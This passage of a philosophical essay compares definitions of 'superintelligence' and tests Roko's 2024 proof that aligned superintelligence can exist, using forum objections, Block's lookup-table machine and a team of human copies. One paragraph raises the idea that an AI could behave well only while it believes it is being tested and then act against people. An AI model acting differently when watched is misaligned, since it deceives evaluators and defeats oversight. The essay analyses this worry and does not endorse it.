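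If people may pick any reference machine, the existence claim is trivial, because they can pick one that makes an idle program about as intelligent as anything can be, and an idle program harms nobody. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory account of which machines are natural.

Fixing the machine doesn't determine what score counts as superintelligent. The maximum score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs up every environment in $E$ and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so no program is superintelligent if the threshold is the maximum. If the threshold is just below it, some programs qualify, and the simplest is a lookup table, a program that stores an output for every possible input. Leike and Hutter show that a long enough table of AIXI's first moves scores as close to AIXI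 as you like, because their version of the score discounts later rewards and the moves after the table runs out hardly matter. Nobody knows where humans would fall on this scale, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge.

Other researchers object to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

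### Better than tens of thousands of experts

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent definition. Google DeepMind published the report in June 2026, and Legg and Hutter are among its authors. It uses "AGI" for a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. An ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks in virtually all domains of human activity. The report compares an ASI with groups partly because one AI system may run as millions of copies at once, which makes it hard to say whether it is an individual. The standard is the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole of humanity could achieve in theory.

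Any definition that compares AI with people has the problem that people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Nothing could then outperform humans, so nothing would count as superintelligent.

Genewein and colleagues block this by limiting what the humans have. The group consists of tens of thousands of experts, about the size of a research field or a large corporation, who work together on a single problem for ten years. They have only the technology, textbooks and other cultural products available in 2010. The AI has to beat such groups reliably and be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". Against 30,000 experts, it would have to outdo 300,000 person-years of work in about a year.

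The block works only if the group couldn't build an ASI first with ten years and 2010 technology. The report states that it couldn't, which is very plausible, since the whole world's AI researchers didn't manage it between 2010 and 2020. But if a group could do it, the bar would again rise out of reach. A cautious user of this definition could forbid the experts to build advanced AI.

The speed requirement rules out some systems that many people would call superintelligent, such as an AI that solves every problem better than the experts but takes five years on each. An optimist therefore can't use a slow, careful system as the example of a superintelligence that turns out well.

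The report also considers and rejects a higher bar, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. Chess engines are close to this bar in chess, because even a grandmaster can add very little to the best engine's play. Genewein and colleagues think the bar might be much higher than their own, since people working with AI may have something to add until AI is far beyond the first ASI. They also think the name is misleading, because even if people could add nothing to the thinking, somebody would still have to use the system to produce things people find worthwhile.

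The least capable system that meets the report's threshold is probably an enormous collective of expert-level AIs, all running much faster than people. This threshold makes the existence claim hard to prove, because the optimist has to show that a system that does the work of an entire scientific field ten times as fast would turn out well. But few pessimists could object that the example was too weak to count as superintelligence. The threshold is deliberately coarse but specific enough to argue about.

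### How loose usage moves the word

In one forum dispute, some participants use "superintelligence" for anything smarter than any human, and others only for something smarter than humanity as a whole. One participant, who proposes calling the second kind "overwhelming superintelligence", thinks people could build the first kind without everyone dying, but that the second would probably kill everyone unless its makers hit a narrow target. This person therefore accepts that superintelligence can turn out well in the weaker sense, which is still a substantial claim, but is very pessimistic about the stronger sense, where a good outcome is hard to achieve.

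Another participant objects that whether an AI overwhelms people depends on their defences as well as on its intelligence. The new name creates a further problem if "overwhelming" comes to mean that the system actually defeats humanity. The definition would then rule out a good outcome, and the claim that a good outcome is impossible would become trivial.

Campaigners tend to choose the stronger meaning. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that calls for a halt to AGI and superintelligence, defines the latter as "outperforming collective human expertise", which makes the existence claim hard to establish. It adds that superintelligence is "by definition unpredictable by us". Including this in the definition concedes a lot to the pessimists, because a proof that a system will turn out well is a kind of prediction. It is safer to treat unpredictability as a claim that needs an argument.

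The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each human individually or all humans combined. The existence claim is substantial on the first reading and hard to establish on the second. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. That condition would make little sense if superintelligence were unsafe by definition.

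Companies have the opposite incentive. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that Microsoft was working towards "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. This definition makes it nearly trivial that a humanist superintelligence has good outcomes, but it leaves open whether such a system is possible, which was the original question.

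Suleyman also expects these systems to be specialised, which makes his definition easier to meet. Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences but distinguishes them from general superintelligence. If a specialised system is enough, a program that predicts protein shapes already makes the existence claim true.

The US government uses the term most broadly. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, though it left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November. Under this usage, a spam filter is a superintelligence with good outcomes, so the claim that such a superintelligence can exist is trivial, and pessimists don't dispute it.

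In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), the philosopher Charles Stevenson explained why such changes are tempting. A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force. In one of his examples, people admire "culture", which they connect with wide reading and knowledge of the arts. A speaker then declares that "true" culture is imaginative sensitivity. Listeners who accept this definition start to admire imaginatively sensitive people, although nobody has given them a reason to. Words like "true" and "real" often signal a persuasive definition.

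"Humanist superintelligence" names one kind of superintelligence, just as "friendly dog" names one kind of dog. It would become a persuasive definition if someone said that only a humanist system was truly superintelligent. Pessimists can do the same for their side by reserving the word for systems that no one can control.

### Replacing the word without changing the subject

People can also have honest reasons for giving a word a new meaning. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with a more exact one "explication", and in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he gave four criteria for a good replacement. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, and it should have exact rules for its use. It should also be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws or theorems, and as simple as the other three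 criteria allow.

Carnap's example was "fish". The everyday word used to cover whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that leaves them out. The new concept differs from the old one, but many more generalizations are true of the animals it covers. Carnap thought a replacement could be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false.

By these criteria, Bostrom's definition is simple and similar to what people mean by the word, but far from exact. The Legg-Hutter score is exact once someone has fixed the reference machine and a threshold, and it has led to many theorems. Its weakness is its lack of similarity to ordinary usage, as the idle program shows. The DeepMind definition is much closer to ordinary usage than the score and more exact than Bostrom's, but it is not simple.

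P. F. Strawson, a philosopher of ordinary language, objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a technical one changes the subject and doesn't help people who are puzzled by the everyday one. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes, but that some jobs need a specialised tool.

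Both have a point, and which matters more depends on what the pessimist fears. A pessimist who fears that AI will outwit humanity learns nothing from a proof about high scores on a badly chosen reference machine. But the same pessimist might be content to replace "superintelligence" with the DeepMind threshold, because anything that meets it could plausibly outwit a great many people.

Before anyone starts on a proof, the two sides can check whether they accept the same definition. The optimist describes the least capable system that meets the proposed definition and asks the pessimist, "If this turned out well, would you withdraw your claim?" A pessimist who says no has something stronger in mind, and the optimist needs a more demanding definition. Similarly, optimists can ask anyone who offers an impossibility proof whether its definition leaves out any system that person would call superintelligent.

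The DeepMind bar is the best of these definitions for an existence proof because it is demanding and doesn't mention outcomes. Someone who means "smarter than all of humanity together" will still want a more demanding one. An impossibility proof should use a definition at least as loose as level 5 of Morris and colleagues' scale, or it will miss systems that many people would call superintelligent.

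| Meaning | Better than whom, and at what | By how much | Cheapest thing that qualifies | Existence claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any one person, at everything intellectual | "Far" | Nothing, if read literally; otherwise a fast team of expert-level AIs | Substantial |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, in virtually all domains | "Greatly" | A fast team of expert-level AIs | Substantial |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | Every skilled person, at most non-physical tasks | Any margin | A system slightly better than the best specialists | Substantial |
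| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, top level | Expert teams, in every family of test tasks | Enough to be statistically clear | A self-improving system with a small lead | Substantial |
| Legg-Hutter score, any reference machine | Nobody in particular | Close to the maximum | A program that does nothing | Trivial |
| Legg-Hutter score, fixed natural machine | Nobody in particular | Depends on the threshold | A lookup table | Substantial or hard, depending on the threshold |
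| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology, at virtually all tasks | Reliably, and about ten times faster | A huge, very fast collective of expert-level AIs | Hard |
| "Human obsolescence" | The same system with people helping it | People add almost nothing | Unclear, but probably well beyond the previous row | Hard |
| "Overwhelming superintelligence" | Humanity as a whole | Overwhelmingly | Unclear | Hard |
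| Statement on Superintelligence | "All humans", at essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | Depends on whether "all" means each or together | Substantial or hard |
| "Humanist superintelligence" | Not specified | Not specified | A helpful specialised system | Trivial if specialised systems count |
| US executive order | Nobody | No margin | A spam filter | Trivial |

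## Testing an existence proof: Roko's 2024 argument

In September 2024 Roko published a nonconstructive proof that aligned superintelligence is possible. Roko had seen many people claim that it might be impossible even in principle, and wrote that before this proof the idea could still have turned out to be a logical contradiction.

Roko's proof does not use a definition of "superintelligence". Roko compares a machine with a group of humans and argues that a machine could achieve whatever the humans could. The reconstruction below follows Roko's discussion of the steps with several readers in the comments.

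### The proof

1. A state of the world is reachable if a group of humans could in principle bring it about by using their hands, voices and so on.
2. The number of reachable states is finite.
3. So one of them is the best (or several tie).
4. Some list of actions by the group leads to the best reachable state.
5. A superintelligence is a computational process in a finite physical world, so every superintelligence is a finite Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates.
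6. A lookup table that issues the actions on the list is also a finite Boolean circuit.
7. If this table controls the same hands and voices, or robots that do the same job, the best reachable state comes about. The table is therefore aligned.
8. Therefore an aligned superintelligence exists.

By "aligned" Roko means only that the state people want is the one they get.

Roko argues that the number of states is finite because each can be described by a limited list of instructions for reaching it. The list has at most as many bits as there are neurons in all human brains. With 8 billion people and about 86 billion neurons each, that is roughly $7 \times 10^{20}$ bits, which allows for about $2^{7 \times 10^{20}}$ different lists, an enormous but finite number. The proof also allows some leeway in the result, so reaching a state doesn't require placing every atom exactly.

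Roko also appealed to the Bekenstein bound, the physical limit on how much information a region of space can hold, given its size and energy. For an object with the mass and volume of a human brain, the limit is about $2.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits. Roko admitted not knowing what happens to the argument if physics allows infinite computation.

The claim that a lookup table is a Boolean circuit is standard. Take a staircase light with one switch upstairs ($u$) and one downstairs ($d$), each either up (1) or down (0):

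| $u$ | $d$ | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 0 | on |
| 1 | 1 | off |

To turn the table into a circuit, write an AND for each row in which the light is on, and join these with an OR:

$$\text{light} = (\neg u \wedge d) \vee (u \wedge \neg d).$$

The same recipe works for any finite table, with one such circuit for each bit of output. The circuits get very big because each extra bit of input doubles the number of rows. A table with 300 bits of input has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This size matters for a claim that somebody could build such a table, but not for a proof that the table exists as a mathematical object.

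### Objections that Roko can probably answer

A finite set of states has a best member only if people's preferences rank the states consistently. If people prefer wealth to leisure, leisure to fame and fame to wealth, none of the three is best. One commenter doubted that human preferences are coherent enough for Roko's purposes, or that any universal method could make them so. Roko replied that alignment is about turning a preference ordering into actions, so the lack of an ordering is a different problem. The commenter thought that until people solve that problem, the phrase "alignment problem" has no clear meaning.

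Roko claims only that a good outcome exists, though, so the argument doesn't require a best state. Even people with muddled preferences can agree that some reachable states are good. A world in which nobody starves and everyone is free would be enough, even if nobody can say whether it is better than every alternative.

Another commenter pointed out that a real AI affects the world through more than its outputs. For example, its computation gives off heat, and it has to produce the right output at the right time. Roko answered that the table is a mathematical object with no physical footprint and is in effect infinitely fast. This answer works if "possible in principle" means "free of contradiction", but not if it means "possible under the laws of physics". On physical possibility, Roko also claimed that a compact program approximating the table would easily fit in the world and give off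 less heat than a team of human advisers.

Something like this is plausible. If the world held no surprises, a machine could work through the list of instructions, which at $7 \times 10^{20}$ bits would take up about 90 exabytes, less than the world's computers can already store. If there were surprises, the machine would need a different response to each, and it is much less clear how small a program for that could be.

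The commenter drocta raised a related worry with a counting argument. If there are $N$ possible states of the world, there are $2^N$ functions that answer yes or no for each state, which is always more than $N$. With 3 states, there are 8 such functions. So some functions exist mathematically although no state of the world contains a machine that computes them. Roko replied that the proof claims only that the function exists. But as drocta said, if nothing could carry out that function, or any other that would do the job, aligned superintelligence would seem to be impossible. The counting argument doesn't show that Roko's table is one of the functions no machine could compute, so it reveals a gap in the proof but doesn't refute it.

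### From a circuit to a superintelligence

The more serious objection, also from drocta, concerns the conclusion. Let $C$ be the set of finite Boolean circuits, $S$ the set of superintelligences and $t$ the lookup table. Roko argues that

$$S \subseteq C \qquad\text{and}\qquad t \in C,$$

but the conclusion requires $t \in S$, which doesn't follow, just as a bird that flies needn't be a penguin. The proof gives no reason to count the table as a superintelligence.

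The argument's premises could all be true without the table being superintelligent. Suppose people would reach the best possible state by pressing a certain button and then leaving everything alone. A table that presses the button and stops would be aligned in Roko's sense, but it would have almost no intelligence.

drocta did not think that aligned superintelligence is impossible, and in fact expected that one exists, at least mathematically. The complaint was only that this proof doesn't establish it.

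Roko first replied by asking whether it isn't enough that the table achieves the best possible outcome. When drocta disagreed, Roko explained that people use the word "superintelligence" without a precise definition. They clearly mean some computational process, but in colloquial use they never say which processes qualify. Roko therefore asserted that any computational process that achieves the best possible outcome for you is a superintelligence. Roko expected no one to disagree, and asked anyone who did to state what other property a superintelligence must have.

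With this addition the argument is valid. It uses "achieves the best possible outcome" as the sufficient condition for superintelligence that the proof was missing, and the table meets it. But the button-pressing table shows that this condition isn't sufficient on any ordinary meaning of "superintelligence". Luck can also produce the best possible outcome. If someone tossed a coin to choose each bit of the instructions, there is a minuscule chance that they would write exactly the list that leads to the best state, and that wouldn't make the coin a superintelligence.

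The addition also changes what pessimists have to deny. If achieving the best outcome is enough to make something a superintelligence, the impossibility claim implies that no computational process could achieve the best outcome. Pessimists needn't believe that, because their claim is about programs vastly more capable than people. They can accept that some program, perhaps a very simple one, would do a great deal of good.

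### drocta's parody and comparisons

drocta made the same point with a parody, while admitting that it was somewhat unfair and left out almost all of Roko's argument. Suppose we achieve the best possible outcome by some method. There is nothing more that we would want from a superintelligence, so let's call the method, whatever it was, "a superintelligence". Then a superintelligence can produce the best possible outcome.

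The method in the parody could be a treaty or a vaccination campaign. Roko's proof is stronger because it gives a reason to think that a machine could issue the instructions, which is some evidence against the view that only humans can bring about good outcomes. But the parody gets from "best outcome" to "superintelligence" in the same way as Roko does, and the part of the proof about finite states and circuits doesn't support that step.

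In another of drocta's examples, someone argues that a superintelligence can lead to good outcomes, defining "a superintelligence" as a computer with a clock speed above some number $N$. They may well be right about such computers, but this shouldn't convince anybody who doubted that superintelligence can lead to good outcomes, since presumably none of them had clock speed in mind. The clock-speed definition is exact, so precision alone would not have made Roko's proof work. The definition also has to be close enough to what the doubters mean.

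drocta also compared the proof with an argument about politics. Some people believe that a certain political ideology, which nobody has defined very well, can never lead to good outcomes. Now replace Roko's computer program with government procedures. Among all the procedures a government could follow, some achieve the best results that a government can achieve, and we decide to count those as an example of the ideology.

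This argument would fail if applied to technocracy, loosely understood as rule by experts. The best possible procedures might turn out to be elected village councils with no experts. Calling these councils "technocracy" would not and should not persuade a critic of technocracy. The critic would reply that technocracy typically has certain properties, such as giving power to specialists and keeping voters at a distance, and that nobody has shown these to be compatible with good government. As drocta observed, this reply is fair even if the properties are fuzzy and people disagree about how to define them precisely. The argument doesn't show that the properties are compatible with the best results under even one precise definition.

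### One reasonable meaning would be enough

To count as a superintelligence, according to drocta, something has to be more intelligent than any human, in some reasonable sense of "more intelligent" that the prover may choose. If the prover then shows that a program more intelligent than all humans in that sense is compatible with the best possible outcome, drocta would accept that this has been shown for a reasonable sense of "superintelligence". The objection is easy to misread as demanding an agreed definition before anyone may prove anything. Roko seems to have read it that way, since the reply was that nobody has a definition.

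A supervaluationist would ask for a proof that holds on every admissible meaning of "superintelligence." A proof that holds on one reasonable meaning is weaker, and a pessimist could still say they had a stronger meaning in mind. But it would at least be a proof about superintelligence, and the two sides could then argue about whether it extends to the stronger meaning.

drocta added a condition for the word "aligned". It might not be enough for the superintelligence to exist alongside the best outcome, because it might also have to produce it. Suppose a superintelligence sits switched on in a vault, doing nothing, while people make the world wonderful without its help. Superintelligence would then be compatible with a wonderful world, but few people would say that this one had been much use. Roko's proof has no trouble with this condition, since the table does issue the actions that lead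 to the best state.

### Opponents who mean something else

Another reader objected that the argument relied on Roko's own definitions of "aligned" and "superintelligence", so it did not show that people who define those words differently are wrong to call aligned superintelligence impossible. Roko replied that it was hard to see how anyone could argue with those definitions.

But some people who make the impossibility claim do use the words differently. In another forum discussion, a commenter called the alignment of "superintelligent, learning, goal-seeking entities" flat out impossible. That description excludes a fixed lookup table, which doesn't learn. The commenter also put the chance of avoiding doom at about one in six if someone builds superintelligence, with almost all of that chance coming from AI keeping humans as pets. The commenter counted even that scenario as a failure of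 alignment because the AI would make the decision, not us. This person could accept every step of Roko's proof, apart from calling the table a superintelligence, without changing any of these views.

The conclusion of Roko's proof doesn't follow unless we stipulate that achieving the best outcome is enough for superintelligence. It then follows, but no longer contradicts what the pessimists believe.

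Roko's challenge to name a missing property is still a good one, because an impossibility argument has to start from a necessary condition for superintelligence. A pessimist who rejects each proposed example without ever saying what would count makes the impossibility claim impossible to refute, but also gives nobody a reason to believe it.

However, the challenge doesn't shift the burden of proof as far as Roko needed. A premise isn't true just because its critics are slow to offer an alternative. In any case, drocta did name a property, namely being more intelligent than any human.

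It isn't clear how well Roko's table meets that standard. No real group of people would be likely to find the best list of actions, so the table would get far better results than any real government or company. But a group of humans could in principle achieve anything the table does. Roko said it is fine if AIs can reach more states than humans can. That is true if the aim is to show that a machine can do as well as people. But a pessimist worried about machines that can do things far beyond all of humanity will want an example that can do those things.

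### Examples that start from intelligence

Other existence arguments begin with a system that people have some independent reason to call superintelligent. Stuart Armstrong, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended a narrow version of the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent. He argued that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, both as impractical theoretical agents and as physically possible ones. His theoretical example is AIXI, the top scorer on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. The difficulty is now showing that the outcome would be good, because an agent with a good-sounding goal may still do terrible things in pursuit of it.

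A commenter on Roko's proof sketched a constructive version with the same strength and the same difficulty. The first step is to build a superintelligence that can model people and the world very accurately. The system then predicts how desirable people would find each possible state, gives less weight to people who are drunk or ill, accounts for those who would change their minds later, and averages the results. It lowers the scores of states for which its predictions are uncertain, then aims for the state with the highest score.

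Roko considered this kind of search dangerous. If you look for the childminder with the best ratio of quality to cost among 20 local ones, you will probably be fine. If you search every possible arrangement of matter in a box of 8 cubic metres, you are likely to find something that scores very well but would be dangerous to your child. The commenter replied that the penalty for uncertainty grows with the size of the search. Choosing one option out of 20 takes just over 4 bits of selection, while searching the box takes more bits than there are atoms in a few grams of carbon, so the system has to stay much closer to what it knows well. It is hard to say whether a large enough penalty would leave the system able to do anything useful.

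Roko later offered a better example than the lookup table, an organisation made up of AI copies of humans. He assumes that for every human there is a machine whose outputs no detector could statistically tell from that person's, even with $10^{35}$ computing operations. He then imagines the best possible team of up to 10 billion people for running the world, with roughly Earth's current resources, and replaces its members with copies one at a time. If a replacement made a detectable difference to how the world turned out, the rest of the world would be a detector that could tell the copy from the human, which the assumption rules out. So a team entirely of AIs would do as well as the best possible human team.

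Roko calls such a team vastly superhuman. The outcome supports this, and so does the team's resemblance to the kind of superintelligence Bostrom describes as made of many smaller minds. The team might be too slow to meet the DeepMind standard, but drocta asked for only one reasonable meaning of "superintelligence".

The replacement argument has a gap, because differences too small to detect can add up. Suppose no test can detect a change of less than one in a billion in the probability of a catastrophe. Ten billion replacements, each raising the probability by half that amount, would be more than enough to take it from zero to certainty. Exact copies would avoid the problem, and so would very close ones. If each changed the probability by less than one in a trillion, ten billion together would change it by less than 1%.

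## Checking that the example is superintelligent and its outcome good

It is easier to believe that an imagined machine would do no harm if it is very simple, does almost nothing, or behaves exactly like a person. But each of these traits also makes it harder to believe that the machine is superintelligent. People have proposed examples of all three kinds, and a proof that uses one has to show that the same machine is both superintelligent and good.

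### A lookup table that can hold a conversation

Roko's table issues one fixed list of actions whatever happens, so its reply to any question would be the next action on the list. A table with a reply for every situation would be a better candidate for superintelligence. The philosopher Ned Block described one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to refute the behaviourist view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The usual test of this capacity is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

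Block's machine works like this:

1. English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
2. A huge team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
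4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so behaviourists have to call it intelligent. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the programmer who thought of the pun is the clever one. He argues that the same method would work for a robot. Its eyes could produce a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such series of a given length, so programmers could list a response to each.

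One objection is that Block has merely redefined "intelligent". He answers with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. The man copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Onlookers take him for a genius until they learn his method. They can then change their minds about him without changing what they mean by "intelligent", because the ordinary concept already allows for misleading performances.

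*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply on behalf of behaviourism, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that we can be so sure it lacks intelligence. Suppose a program models a person's mind well enough to be intelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by storing results instead of calculating them. A program that squares 1, 2 and 3, for example, can become a table with the entries 1, 4 and 9. Automatic rules could in principle turn the model of the mind into an enormous table, without a team of writers, and McDermott argues that this table might be as intelligent as the original program.

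The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence be defined more strictly, as the capacity to respond sensibly without needing computing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block replied that this gives up behaviourism, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine. It is also unclear whether a system must avoid exponential growth altogether or only postpone it for long enough. Human brains might not meet the first requirement, and some version of the table might meet the second.

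Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else. Most definitions of "superintelligence" are about performance instead, and Bostrom deliberately leaves open how the system works. Under such a definition, a lookup table qualifies if its entries are good enough, whether or not it thinks. Pessimists who expect disaster because of what superintelligences would do should accept the table as a fair example, since it would do the same things. Pessimists whose arguments depend on how superintelligences think or learn can reject it.

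But the table doesn't help much with showing that the outcome would be good. Any behaviour that lasts for a limited time has a corresponding table, so a superintelligent table with good outcomes exists, at least mathematically, if some pattern of behaviour is both far beyond human ability and good. The optimist and the pessimist disagree about whether there is such a pattern.

The table is also far too big to build. Block considers an estimate of $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and about 100 sentences in an hour, which makes $10^{1500}$ conversations. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass under the laws of physics. He assumes that speech carries 5 bits of information per word at 200 words a minute, or about 16.7 bits a second. There are then roughly

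$$2^{16.7\,t}$$

possible conversations lasting $t$ seconds. At ten seconds this is already about $10^{50}$, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. A store with a radius of one mile that holds a terabit per cubic centimetre would be enough for 5.6 seconds. Even with one bit in every Planck volume, which is about $10^{-105}$ cubic metres, the limit is only about 27 seconds, because signals would take too long to cross a larger store. As Shieber remarks in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that is "no Turing Test at all".

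This isn't a problem for Block, who only needs the idea of the machine to be free of contradiction. An optimist can likewise use the table against someone who thinks "good superintelligence" is a contradiction. The table doesn't help against someone who thinks the laws of physics rule out a good superintelligence, because those laws rule out the table too.

### A superintelligence that holds back

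Many people assume that a superintelligence would keep improving itself. The commenter mishka, discussing Roko's 2024 proof, suggested that a system that refused ever to modify itself might not count as superintelligent, since even humans often modify themselves when they see a benefit. If that is right, and if the kind of self-modification that superintelligence requires always leads to disaster, then no superintelligence can be safe.

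Roko asked for a definition. mishka answered that a superintelligence can beat humans "in all endeavours by miles" and, when asked how many humans, said 10 billion. Roko then pointed out that humans can also refrain from doing AI research. By mishka's definition, a superintelligence must beat 10 billion people at this too, so it must be capable of refraining for as long as the universe lasts. It must also be at least as good as a human at permanently disabling itself, or it would be subhuman at that task.

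mishka objected that being powerless isn't a skill, so nothing can be better at it than people are. A system that disables itself also stops being a superintelligence. But mishka accepted that a system can be better than people at refraining from using an ability it still has, and made an informal argument from this:

1. A very capable system can make choices, including the choice not to act.
2. So it can refrain from doing harm.
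3. So there could be a superintelligence that does refrain, and that leaves the world no worse than it would have been otherwise.

mishka found this more convincing than Roko's formal proof and concluded that the impossibility claim looks wrong.

A system that is able to refrain may not do so, just as most people could give up sugar but few do. However, the existence claim needs only one possible system that does refrain. Pessimists could deny that there is one by arguing that every sufficiently intelligent system would have an overriding reason to act, but they would have to say what that reason is and why no design could lack it.

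A system that holds back can also remain superintelligent. Block distinguishes the capacity to act intelligently from the disposition to do so, and points out that someone who always pretends to be stupid has the capacity without the disposition. Most definitions of superintelligence require only the capacity. A system still meets them if it could do the work of a whole scientific field but chooses not to, while one that has wrecked its own circuits does not.

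Roko's inference depends on taking "all endeavours" literally. But the definition then excludes every system, because nothing can far outperform a person at doing no AI research for an afternoon, which a sleeping person already does perfectly. We could exempt tasks that leave no room for improvement, but that would exempt this one too. Resisting temptation for a billion years does leave much room for improvement, so Roko's example of the lifetime of the universe would still count.

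Roko conceded that mishka could modify the definition to deal with self-disabling. Roko also thought it a poor definition because it assumes that all problems lie on a single scale of difficulty, so that any system good enough for the hardest is good enough for the rest. Boldness and restraint are different abilities, and a system could be far better than people at AI research but much worse at refraining from it. Such a system would fail mishka's definition, even though most people would call it superintelligent and have good reason to worry about it.

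mishka's example is therefore a fairly good one for the word "superintelligence". Its weakness is that the outcome is only good in a thin sense. Another commenter in the same discussion observed that an "aligned" superintelligence that does nothing isn't technically a contradiction, but nobody would be satisfied with it in practice.

### An organisation of human copies

Roko's *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* describes a team of human copies that does useful work. The proof assumes that AIs can pass a strong form of the Turing test, in which every human has a machine copy that no detector can tell from the original. The detector can be any combination of people and machines that uses at most $10^{35}$ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations (one version of the post says $10^{30}$). It compares many copies of the human with many copies of the machine over, say, a year of life, in ordinary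 conditions such as being sleepy, surprised or slightly tipsy.

Roko gives two definitions of "friendly" AI:

- Friendly in sense (i): the AI leads to the same outcome, or the same probabilities of various outcomes, as continuing the current system of human government.
- Friendly in sense (ii): the AI does as well as the best possible team of up to 10 billion humans with roughly Earth's resources. A utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a score, determines what counts as doing well.

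Roko uses the one-by-one replacement argument for both senses. A copy that made a detectable difference to the world would fail the test. For sense (i), the copies replace everyone who now has any power over the world, starting with the US president. For sense (ii), they replace the members of the best possible team.

The size of the detector matters because the detector here is everyone else on Earth, watching what happens. A common rough estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second, so 10 billion people do about $10^{25}$. At that rate they would use up $10^{30}$ operations in just over a day, but $10^{35}$ would last them about 300 years. So if the detector is limited to $10^{30}$ operations, the assumption doesn't cover differences that take a week to appear. Roko thinks a much smaller detector around each person would work roughly as well, but admits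 this would make the proof less clean.

Commenters worried that an AI could pass the test by deception. jimrandomh compared it to a test for trustworthy bank tellers. A con artist can pass, get the job and then steal everything, and an AI could likewise imitate a human only while it thinks somebody is testing it. Roko replied that the strong Turing test is a mathematical criterion, like a building's centre of mass, rather than a procedure that anyone carries out, and that an AI that behaves differently when nobody is looking doesn't meet it. This is a good reply if the question is whether a friendly AI could exist, but people who wanted to build one would still need some way to tell an AI that meets the criterion from one that only pretends to.

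Another commenter suggested that copies might be perfect substitutes individually but behave unexpectedly as a group, as a pile of sand can suddenly collapse when one more grain is added. The proof can deal with this because the detector may include machines, so when the thousandth copy takes over, the world that tests it includes the 999 earlier ones.

Block would probably question whether the copies are intelligent. He describes a robot whose computer uses a description of your psychology to work out what you would say. He then replaces the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a Chinese manual about your mind. When someone asks in English for your favourite philosopher, the person looks up which noise you would make and has the robot say "Heraclitus", without understanding the question or the answer. Block calls such devices "arguably" unintelligent and admits his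 argument is incomplete. He also allows that a machine might really think if its inner states caused one another in the same pattern as ours. Roko considers only behaviour important, and most definitions of superintelligence are also based only on behaviour.

Whether the team is superintelligent depends on whom it has to beat. The DeepMind bar is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and a team of 10 billion is more than 300,000 times as large as a group of 30,000. Roko also allows the team to include any humans who could naturally exist, so every member might be exceptionally gifted. The team would very likely produce better work than the experts. Working ten times as fast is harder, because some problems have to be solved one step after another, and extra people don't speed up those steps. Running the copies faster would, but anyone can tell a person from a copy that thinks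 ten times as fast, so the replacement argument would no longer guarantee that the team behaves like the humans it replaced.

A team that is friendly in sense (ii) would also do much better than humanity does now, since humanity is far from the best possible team. But it cannot meet mishka's standard of far outperforming 10 billion people. If those people are as well chosen and organised as possible, the proof shows that the copies only equal them. The copies' exact match with humans makes the outcome trustworthy but also prevents them from being better than humans.

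Roko could raise the limit and start with the best possible team of a trillion humans, which a trillion copies would match. That team can do at least as well as 10 billion people, because most of its members could do nothing. It isn't obvious that the copies would do much better than 10 billion people with only one Earth's resources. And if "humanity as a whole" means any number of people, organised as well as possible, no team of copies can surpass it. Roko accepts that the team "may not be the most powerful possible AI", and a pessimist who fears minds unlike any human mind will want a different example.

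### What counts as a good outcome

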